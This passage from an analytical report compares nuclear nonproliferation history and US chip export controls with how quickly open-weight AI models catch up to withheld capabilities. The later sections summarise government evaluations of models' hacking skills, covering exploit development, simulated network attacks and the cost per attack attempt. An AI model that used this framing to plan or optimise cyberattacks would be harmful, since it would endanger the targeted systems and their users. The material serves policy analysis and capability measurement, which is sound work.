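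Recipients also differed from other countries in ways that could explain the gap. For instance, they were more industrialised and more likely to have a long-standing enemy. Kroenig therefore used a statistical model that estimates each country's chance of acquiring a bomb in a given year while allowing for such differences. He also ran it on just the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, and on a smaller sample that paired recipients with similar countries that had received no sensitive help.

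The table converts Kroenig's results into multiples. A figure of 8 means that sensitive help made a country eight times as likely to acquire a bomb in any given year. The ranges are based on his reported standard errors.

| Comparison | Countries | Estimated effect of sensitive help | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for other differences | 156 | 28 times | 4 to 179 |
| Allowing for industry, wealth, enemies, allies and other factors | 156 | 8 times | 2 to 28 |
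| Same, but only countries with a weapons programme | 18 | 4 times | 1.1 to 17 |
| Recipients paired with similar countries | 48 | 13 times | 1.7 to 96 |

Every estimate is in the same direction, but the ranges are so wide that the size of the effect is mostly guesswork. The result also depends on very few countries. It remains statistically significant if Kroenig leaves out China, Israel or Pakistan, but not if he leaves out any two. Domestic industry seems to matter even more than help from abroad. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about 31 times as likely to acquire a bomb in a given year as one that fell short, and refusing to share nuclear technology does not change that.

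Kroenig also counts only help that governments chose to give. His list leaves out Britain's wartime work with the Americans and the information Soviet spies obtained. If those counted, five of the nine countries that acquired a bomb would have had major outside help. Outside knowledge would then look more important, but official refusals would look less effective, because the Soviet Union got the knowledge anyway.

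Sensitive help supplies the last pieces of a weapons programme. Researchers disagree more about peaceful help, such as training scientists or building reactors. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish it, especially if they faced a security threat. He argues that peaceful help makes a bomb easier to build, which tempts governments that would not otherwise have tried.

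Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated these findings with Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as the findings. Kroenig's own data had already provided one reason to doubt them. Countries that received help with building a reactor appeared less likely to acquire a bomb, though the result was statistically significant only in some versions of his test. He suggested that countries might be giving up the chance of a bomb in exchange for peaceful technology.

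*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries building or running nuclear power stations were not significantly more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries with a weapons programme, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed. So few countries have acquired a bomb that the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result is still surprising, because a power programme trains physicists and engineers, produces plutonium in its reactors, and gives a government a peaceful reason to buy an enrichment plant.

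Miller thinks two political effects offset these technical ones. A power programme makes a secret weapons project easier to detect, because the country keeps buying equipment abroad, spies can watch its reactors and scientists, and inspectors can usually visit its facilities. A country that relies on nuclear power also has more to lose from sanctions. Suppliers created much of this protection because they feared peaceful technology would spread the bomb. Miller's findings therefore support sharing under inspection, but provide little evidence about what would happen if suppliers shared without conditions.

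The type of peaceful nuclear help a country receives may also matter. Miller reports that *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) linked weapons programmes to the IAEA's technical aid with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. That work can be a short step from making bomb material. Most of this research suggests that help supplying the last missing piece is dangerous, but the evidence on help with ordinary reactors is mixed.

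Other researchers doubt that help makes much difference. Alexander Montgomery argues that a country without long practical experience will struggle even with good designs and equipment, and in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) he describes how outside help can slow a programme down. Libya received centrifuge technology and a bomb design from Pakistan but gave up its programme without making a bomb. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), by contrast, R. Scott Kemp examines the history of centrifuges in about 20 countries and concludes that even developing countries may now be able to build them without foreign help.

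Refusing help achieves less than Kroenig's figures suggest if some recipients would have failed even with it, as Montgomery argues, or if some excluded countries could succeed without it, as Kemp argues. But being able to build a centrifuge is only part of making a bomb, and many countries that could probably do it have never tried.

### Who asks for help and who gets it

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because countries that want a bomb are more likely to ask for help with one, so the countries that receive help would have been more likely to build a bomb even without it.

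Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb. Half of those 20 build one, whether or not they receive help, and the other 80 never try. Twelve of the countries that want a bomb receive help, and so do eight of the countries that don't want one. Six of the 20 recipients then build a bomb (30%), compared with four of the 80 countries without help (5%). Help appears to multiply the chance of building a bomb by six, even though it had no effect. Comparing only the 20 countries that want a bomb removes this error, because half of those with help succeed, as do half of those without it.

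Kroenig makes this kind of comparison when he looks only at the 18 countries with weapons programmes, and the estimated effect falls by about half. He also pairs similar countries. This is a weaker safeguard, because he can match them on wealth and alliances but not on how much their leaders wanted a bomb.

Suppliers also choose whom to help. Kroenig found in *Exporting the Bomb* that the supplier's own strategic position best explained who gave sensitive nuclear help. Governments were more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to help one they could otherwise dominate. Fuhrmann likewise found in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* that suppliers of peaceful nuclear technology mostly pursued political interests, such as closer ties with fellow democracies, and paid little attention to whether their exports would spread the bomb.

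These choices can bias the results in either direction. A country that shares a dangerous enemy with its supplier has a strong reason to build a bomb with or without help, which makes help look more effective than it is. Help looks less effective than it is if a supplier refuses the countries that seem closest to succeeding, or helps countries too weak to finish alone. To measure the effect of refusal, researchers would ideally compare countries that received the help they asked for with similar countries that were refused. But governments often make such requests in secret, and too few cases are known for a reliable comparison.

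Studies of sanctions have a similar problem. Sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme once it was under way, but in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that they mostly work earlier, by discouraging countries from starting one. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Since then, he finds, the countries that have sought nuclear weapons have mostly been isolated ones with little American trade or protection to lose. Countries that depended on the United States saw how much they would lose and never began, so they do not appear in any count of sanctions imposed. A count of the developers who got around a restriction on AI could understate its effect in the same way, because it would leave out those who gave up the idea in advance.

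### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

Stafford and Trager cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as an example of their bargain, in which a leader shares some knowledge with a laggard that agrees not to race. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology.

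By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that nobody should transfer nuclear weapons to countries without them. Many of those countries objected to a treaty that would permanently allow some countries to have the bomb and not others. Their refusal to sign would have mattered, because some of them were close to being able to build one. In 1958 American intelligence had judged several of them capable of doing so within ten years. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the draft to meet the objectors' demands, which turned the treaty into a trade. Article III now requires that inspections not hamper a country's economic or technological development, and Article IV commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

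Stafford and Trager see the same limits on the gap in nuclear history as in their model. The superpowers made concessions because several countries were close enough to building a bomb to be a threat. Most of the others were far enough from building one that they preferred help with nuclear energy to a long and costly weapons programme.

The historian Dane Swango rejects this account. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and that it was willing to supply some countries that stayed outside the treaty. Technology that a country can get without joining the treaty is not much of a reward for joining. Stafford and Trager reply that the prospect of help with peaceful nuclear technology was still essential to winning over the countries that were giving something up.

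The bargain failed in 1974, when India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whose work Stafford and Trager cite, found that most major suppliers then began to require countries to join non-proliferation agreements before they could receive help, and that this requirement persuaded some countries to join.

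The treaty appears to have been a great success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although Stafford and Trager estimate that about 40 could build them. No country has tested its first bomb while a member of the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, but neither finished.

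It is hard to say how much of this is due to the exchange of technology. Kroenig found that members of the treaty were less likely to acquire a bomb, but countries that did not want one had the least reason to avoid signing. Many members also had other reasons to hold back. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and countries that depended on American trade risked sanctions. Kroenig's main model suggests that an alliance with a nuclear power cuts a country's yearly chance of acquiring a bomb by about 80%, though that estimate is barely statistically significant. Stafford and Trager list alliances among the other causes of restraint, but they think peaceful help was an important factor in persuading Egypt and Ukraine. Egypt's restraint is therefore attributed in this literature both to refusals and to sharing.

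The treaty also does not specify which technologies count as peaceful. Article IV can be read to cover enrichment and reprocessing, and Miller notes that Iran used the treaty to justify acquiring the means to make bomb material. Suppliers have responded by sharing reactors and fuel much more freely than the plants that make the fuel. A country that buys fuel can generate electricity but is still far from having a bomb, and the supplier can stop deliveries if the country breaks its promise.

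### Fissile material and model weights

Some of this history applies fairly directly to AI. Flyorov needed only a library to make his inference, and an AI developer that suddenly stops publishing, or announces that a model is too dangerous to release, shows its rivals what to pursue. Moscow's break with China shows that timing matters, because a recipient can keep using the help it received before the supplier stopped. The British case suggests that an excluded ally may build its own version for status and independence, even when nobody threatens it.

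It is much harder to infer similar delays for AI, because the nuclear delays came largely from the difficulty of making fissile material. Fuchs could pass on a bomb design but not the plutonium for it, and Khan's stolen drawings still left Pakistan with years of engineering. Someone who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. Montgomery thinks recipients of nuclear help often lack practical experience, but that may also be less of an obstacle with AI, because the weights contain most of what the developer's staff taught the model. An attacker would still need some skill to use the model in an operation.

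Theft is therefore a greater threat to a restriction on AI than it was to nuclear secrecy. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any country's lead in AI short-lived. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material, but they mainly limit the training of new models. A thief who has the weights needs far fewer chips.

AI programmes are also harder to monitor than nuclear ones. Enrichment plants and reactors are large buildings full of specialised equipment, and inspectors can weigh the material that goes in and comes out. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Inspectors could find a large training project by its data centre and electricity use, but they could not find a small team fine-tuning an open model on rented machines.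 If finishing a dangerous capability takes only a small team, a promise not to finish it is almost impossible to verify.

Stafford and Trager observe that the early stages of a nuclear weapons programme add nothing to a country's military power, whereas AI research produces useful products along the way. Most countries had no reason to come close to a bomb unless they were thinking of building one. But AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build better coding models, and as Mythos Preview showed, a better coding model may turn out to write exploits as well. An excluded company may therefore produce a substitute without intending to replace what it lost. Effort prompted by the restriction is also harder to detect than in the nuclear case, because the company would have been working on similar models anyway.

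For the same reason, the treaty's separation of peaceful help from dangerous help is harder to apply to AI. Nuclear suppliers can sell reactors that produce electricity without selling enrichment plants. A developer cannot share a model's ability to find flaws for defenders without also sharing its ability to find them for attackers. Hosted access comes closest to selling reactor fuel, because customers get the benefit while the provider keeps the means of producing it and can cut them off.

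That threat works only while customers have no better supplier. The United States once supplied much of the world's reactors and enriched fuel, which let it enforce restraint. Russia now dominates the market, so Miller wants the United States to become a major supplier again. A provider of hosted AI loses the same kind of influence once a good enough open model appears. Nuclear controls were also designed for a few dozen identifiable governments, most of which had a great deal to lose. An AI provider has little influence over criminals, who have made no commitments and whom sanctions are unlikely to deter.

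## Chip export controls and domestic substitutes

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the best AI chips, which are the closest thing in AI to fissile material. China's response is evidence about whether withholding an input slows a rival or builds up the rival's own industry.

Developers train and run large models on accelerators, which combine a processor with *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data very quickly. The American company Nvidia is the leading supplier of accelerators. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that factories need to print the finest circuits on the most advanced processors. A government can restrict the finished accelerator or anything used to make one.

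### The controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of high-end chips, chipmaking equipment and know-how. It tightened the rules a year later, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In December 2024 it also tightened controls on advanced high-bandwidth memory. The department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies cannot supply without a licence. Huawei, the phone and chip company, has been on it since 2019.

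In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, an older accelerator. On 15 January 2026 the government published a rule that replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that, among other conditions, a company could ship no more than half as many chips to China as to American customers, and eligible H200s passing through the United States faced a 25% tariff.

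By May the department had approved exports of more than 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that few chips were arriving even though more buyers had licences. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason. A day earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the US government had moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access.

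### Whether sales keep a rival dependent

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. A customer who can buy the better chip has little reason to buy a domestic one, so domestic makers earn less and get less practice. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made a related argument in January 2026, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia and AMD, which both had a great deal of money at stake, also claimed that selling to China helps American national security, as Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

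Lost sales also leave American companies with less to spend on research. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that a complete break with China would cost them about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year. In the same model, mainland Chinese companies gain only about $9 billion, while companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain a total of $62 billion. If those figures are roughly right, a restriction that allies don't join mostly shifts sales to the allies' companies, at least at first.

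The main reply to Huang is that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that a state chip fund invested in AMEC, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, in 2015, and that AMEC's competitor Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, both before the 2022 controls. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* says the decisive moment for China's leaders came in April 2018, when the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE.

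The ZTE case supports the reply only in part. It shows that China's leaders had committed to developing domestic chips before 2022, but an earlier American restriction led them to do so. The two positions may also be compatible. China wanted its own chip industry before anyone restricted its purchases, and the controls could still have made it try harder, as CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues.

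China's response to the H200 sales of 2026 is evidence against Huang's argument that access to good foreign chips weakens the wish for domestic ones. Chinese companies were keen to buy, and HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had applied to export 3.4 million chips. But Beijing restricted imports to push its technology companies towards domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. American licensing can explain some of the slow start, but not the chips waiting for Beijing's decision, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. China also requires companies seeking a permit for a new chip factory to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to The Decoder's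 *China's semiconductor independence push*.

So Chinese companies behaved much as Huang predicted, but their government overruled them. This is evidence against the idea that selling chips in 2026 would make China dependent again, but it is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the United States had never restricted sales. Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so open sales and dependence did once go together. By 2026 China's supplier had cut it off and then offered an older product with conditions, and in November the supply stopped again.

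Lifting a restriction gives the excluded party the technology but does not restore its confidence that the supply will last. This matters for the argument that a developer can safely withhold a capability now because it can always release it later.

### What restricted firms did

A government's buying policy shows the government's goals, but not whether its companies do more research as a result. Patent counts alone don't show this either. Tom's Hardware's *China semiconductor patent applications skyrocket amid US export restrictions* reports a 42% rise in Chinese chip patent filings, but Chinese filings of all kinds had been growing for decades. Economists estimate the effect of a restriction by comparing the change among restricted firms with the change among similar unrestricted firms over the same years.

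*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule restricting exports of products with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted controls on 77 types of product, then dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, about 10,400 firms in all.

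Other economists have studied the Entity List, which restricts almost everything a listed firm buys from the United States. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) looked at about 28,000 firms that regularly file patents, 182 of them under sanctions, and compared the listed firms with others that had similar patent records. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) and *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) both studied companies on China's stock exchanges. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined the finances of 149 firms on the Entity List, with a comparison group drawn from about 115,000 others.

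| Study | Years | Research spending | Patent applications | Size of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2000–2013 | Up 49% | Up 41% | Sales down 3% |
| Cao and colleagues | 2006–2021 | Not studied | Down 10% | Not studied |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2017–2022 | Up | Up | – |
| Hayakawa and Yang | 2015–2022 | No significant change | Not studied | Assets down 6% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 2012–2024 | Not studied | Not studied | Revenue down 58%, jobs down 33% |

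The 2007 rule gives the clearest sign that controls can spur domestic research. Firms' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55%, so they could not simply buy them elsewhere. Related patent applications by their domestic suppliers rose from about two a year per hundred firms to about nine. But officials chose the 18 dropped products based mainly on military usefulness, and also on how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same thing, so the choice was not random. When Liu and colleagues matched firms by size, growth and research record, patents still rose, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in what the firms could make.

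Cao and colleagues found that the whole fall in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Among firms already filing patents, those without such partners did not file significantly fewer. The firms with American partners seem to have suffered because they could no longer learn from them, and Gan's model calls this kind of learning diffusion. Firms in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields filed slightly more patents, a weaker version of what happened to suppliers after 2007.

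Hayakawa and Yang suspect that some studies have mistaken a fall in firms' assets for an increase in research, because researchers often measure research spending as a share of assets. If a firm spends 10 on research and its assets fall from 100 to 94, its research share rises from 10% to 10.6% although it does no more research. Hayakawa and Yang also found that government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23%, so state money may have kept research going at firms that would otherwise have cut it.

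Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on solvency and concluded that listing makes firms smaller but does not generally drive them out of business. Their sample reveals little about closures, because it includes only firms with at least three years of data after listing. They also could not see whether listed firms moved work to new companies with different names, which would make the losses look larger than they were.

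A restriction can also weaken a rival's reasons to innovate. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares restricted and unrestricted fields of technology. In the restricted fields, American patent filings in China fell by 12% to 40%, and Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad. The study suggests that companies that had made products for American customers had less to gain from developing new products. After 2007, by contrast, suppliers of the restricted goods had more customers at home.

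Product controls therefore look more likely than listing a firm to induce effort, because firms can still buy everything else and their domestic suppliers gain a protected market. The 2022 chip controls are mostly product controls, but none of these studies isolates their effect.

### More effort and a missing part

Chinese companies have made progress that the controls were meant to prevent. American rules were designed to stop Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from making chips more advanced than the 10-nanometre generation. Huawei nevertheless put a more advanced 7-nanometre chip in its Mate 60 phone, which CSIS's *Chip Race, China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel* calls a real breakthrough, though short of the best in the world. Naura filed 779 patents, more than twice as many as in 2020. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the launch of its next flagship accelerator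 from late 2027 to the first quarter of 2027, according to Inc. Russia.

Huawei still produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, it could stay at around 1% through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. It calculates that even if Huawei's production rises from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, its output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's would grow faster.

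Memory supply currently limits Huawei more than processor supply does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month in 2026, and a third of that would be enough for millions of Huawei's processors. But according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese manufacturer can yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

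Chinese chipmakers have turned to the grey market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where it typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of its best accelerator by 20% to 50% in two months. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, has reportedly begun early production runs of HBM. Money is not the obstacle for CXMT, which made a profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

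Commey separates effort from its results by writing an actor's substitution rate as

*λ* = *λ*₀ + *ke*,

where *λ*₀ is the rate without extra effort, *e* is the effort and *k* is how much each unit of effort helps. Subsidies and patriotic purchasing raise *e*. If a factory needs a machine that nobody will sell and that takes a decade to invent, *k* stays close to zero and extra effort achieves very little.

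Commey also notes that when an actor needs several things at once, it has to wait for the slowest. Suppose a country is working on processors and memory at the same time, and obtains them at constant, independent rates of *p* and *q* a year. Its average wait for both is

1/*p* + 1/*q* − 1/(*p* + *q*).

If processors take one year on average and memory takes four, the wait for both averages 4.2 years. Halving the time for processors saves less than two months, while halving the time for memory saves almost two years. A country could therefore double its research on processors, file many more patents and still finish at nearly the same time.

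Alternative routes have the opposite effect, because any one of them is enough and their success rates add up. A Chinese company that cannot buy accelerators at home might smuggle them or rent them in another country. If each of three routes succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, the average wait is 20 months, and closing one route lengthens it only to 30. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres closes part of the rental route. A control on one essential part, such as HBM, can cause a longer delay than a control on one route, as long as nobody finds a substitute for that part.

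China may eventually remove these bottlenecks. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's chips becomes the main limit. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then. The Decoder mentions reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 using second-hand parts, though a prototype is far from ready for daily factory use. Huawei also plans to link up to 100,000 accelerators into one system to make up for the weaker performance of each chip.

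China's share of Nvidia's output is also a misleading measure for a dangerous capability, because a small share of a very large total can be enough for an adequate substitute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators in a single data centre. Inc. Russia reports that leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run finished models. The chip shortage therefore mainly hampers training new frontier models, and does much less to stop someone from fine-tuning an open one.

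## How fast others reach a withheld AI capability

Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, yet Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish some of the strongest models that anyone can download. Researchers regularly measure how far these open models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The usual measure is the *catch-up lag*, the time from when one developer reaches a capability to when another matches it.

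### Matching a model to an earlier one

Researchers measure a lag by giving many models the same tasks, finding the earlier closed model that a new open model equals, and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag doesn't reflect this nine-point gap, because it measures only how long ago closed models reached the open model's level.

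Benchmark scores are imprecise, so it is often unclear which earlier closed model an open model has matched. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. That is slightly above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025), so closed models had passed its level at least five months earlier. But each score could be off by several points, so Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every score. If the open model beats a closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up.

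Epoch AI applied this rule to every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. If the rule required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the 2026 average would be six months.

Comparing release dates alone gives the lag at its smallest, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If open models appear every three months and each is four months behind when it appears, the lag averaged over all days is five and a half months.

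Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that testers who run open models through outside hosting companies may get poorer results than the models can achieve, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

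The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind closed models on a set of tests CAISI had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the lag was about two months. The model came close to GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, scoring 97% on one test where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

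CAISI combines its tests with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI picks the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

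### The lag in computer security

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its first analysis of the cyber lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. The easiest need only a technical background, while the hardest usually need more than ten years of experience. The second is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

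On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In the network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

GLM-5.2 shows how much a lag depends on the test, because several groups measured the same model within weeks of its release.

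| What the test covered | Earlier model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, as used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Several cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber, software, science and mathematics (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

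The CAISI rows come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also found GLM-5.2 well behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits. The lag is longest for the long attack, which requires a model to keep to a plan over many steps. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few networks for testing such attacks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task.

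Open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts wouldn't help if the model always got stuck at the same step. On short tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These are list prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

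AISI tested only cyber skills and warns that the results allow no inference about other capabilities, so a four-month lag in hacking is not evidence that open models are four months behind in biology. AISI also does not think the result predicts whether open models will soon repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The actual lag may be slightly shorter than the measured one, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

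Other estimates are close to AISI's. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research, which measures the length of hacking tasks that models can handle, found open models about 5.7 months behind the best closed ones. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own index of cyber skills. The index and AISI's tests contain different tasks, so this estimate does not mean the gap has widened again.

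An average lag also understates how long it takes to match a model that is well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. If open models follow the trend four to seven months behind, they would need 11 to 14 months to match it.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Outsiders can catch up on most of a capability and still lack the final step. In computer security, they were much closer to the leaders at finding flaws than at turning them into working exploits.

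Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a clear jump only in exploit development. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it. The code library curl was a harder test because it had been heavily checked, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Mythos Preview did help confirm flaws, because writing an exploit is a good way to check that a suspected flaw is real.

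Withholding Mythos Preview therefore did little to limit outsiders' ability to find flaws, but it greatly limited their ability to exploit them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched three months later, in July 2026, is a good test of how much they still lacked. The British and American institutes ran it on Lee and Brumley's ladder, with the same 41 flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

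Those percentages include credit for the lower rungs, which makes K3 look about two-fifths as capable as the leaders. On the top rung, where an attacker can run any code, the leaders succeeded on an average of 20 flaws and K3 on none in 41 attempts. K3's true success rate on flaws like these is therefore probably below 7%. K3 could substitute for the leaders in causing crashes but not in taking over browsers.

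The result on the simulated network was less reassuring, because K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven, and reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, compared with 17 for K3. Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. An unreliable model can therefore be an adequate substitute when failed attempts have little consequence, as in this simulation, which has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

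Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch AI explains that CyberGym tests only whether a model can make a program crash from a description of the flaw, and suspects that the leading models were already scoring about as high as the test could measure. Crashes are near the bottom of Lee and Brumley's ladder, on which GLM-5.3 still trailed both American models.

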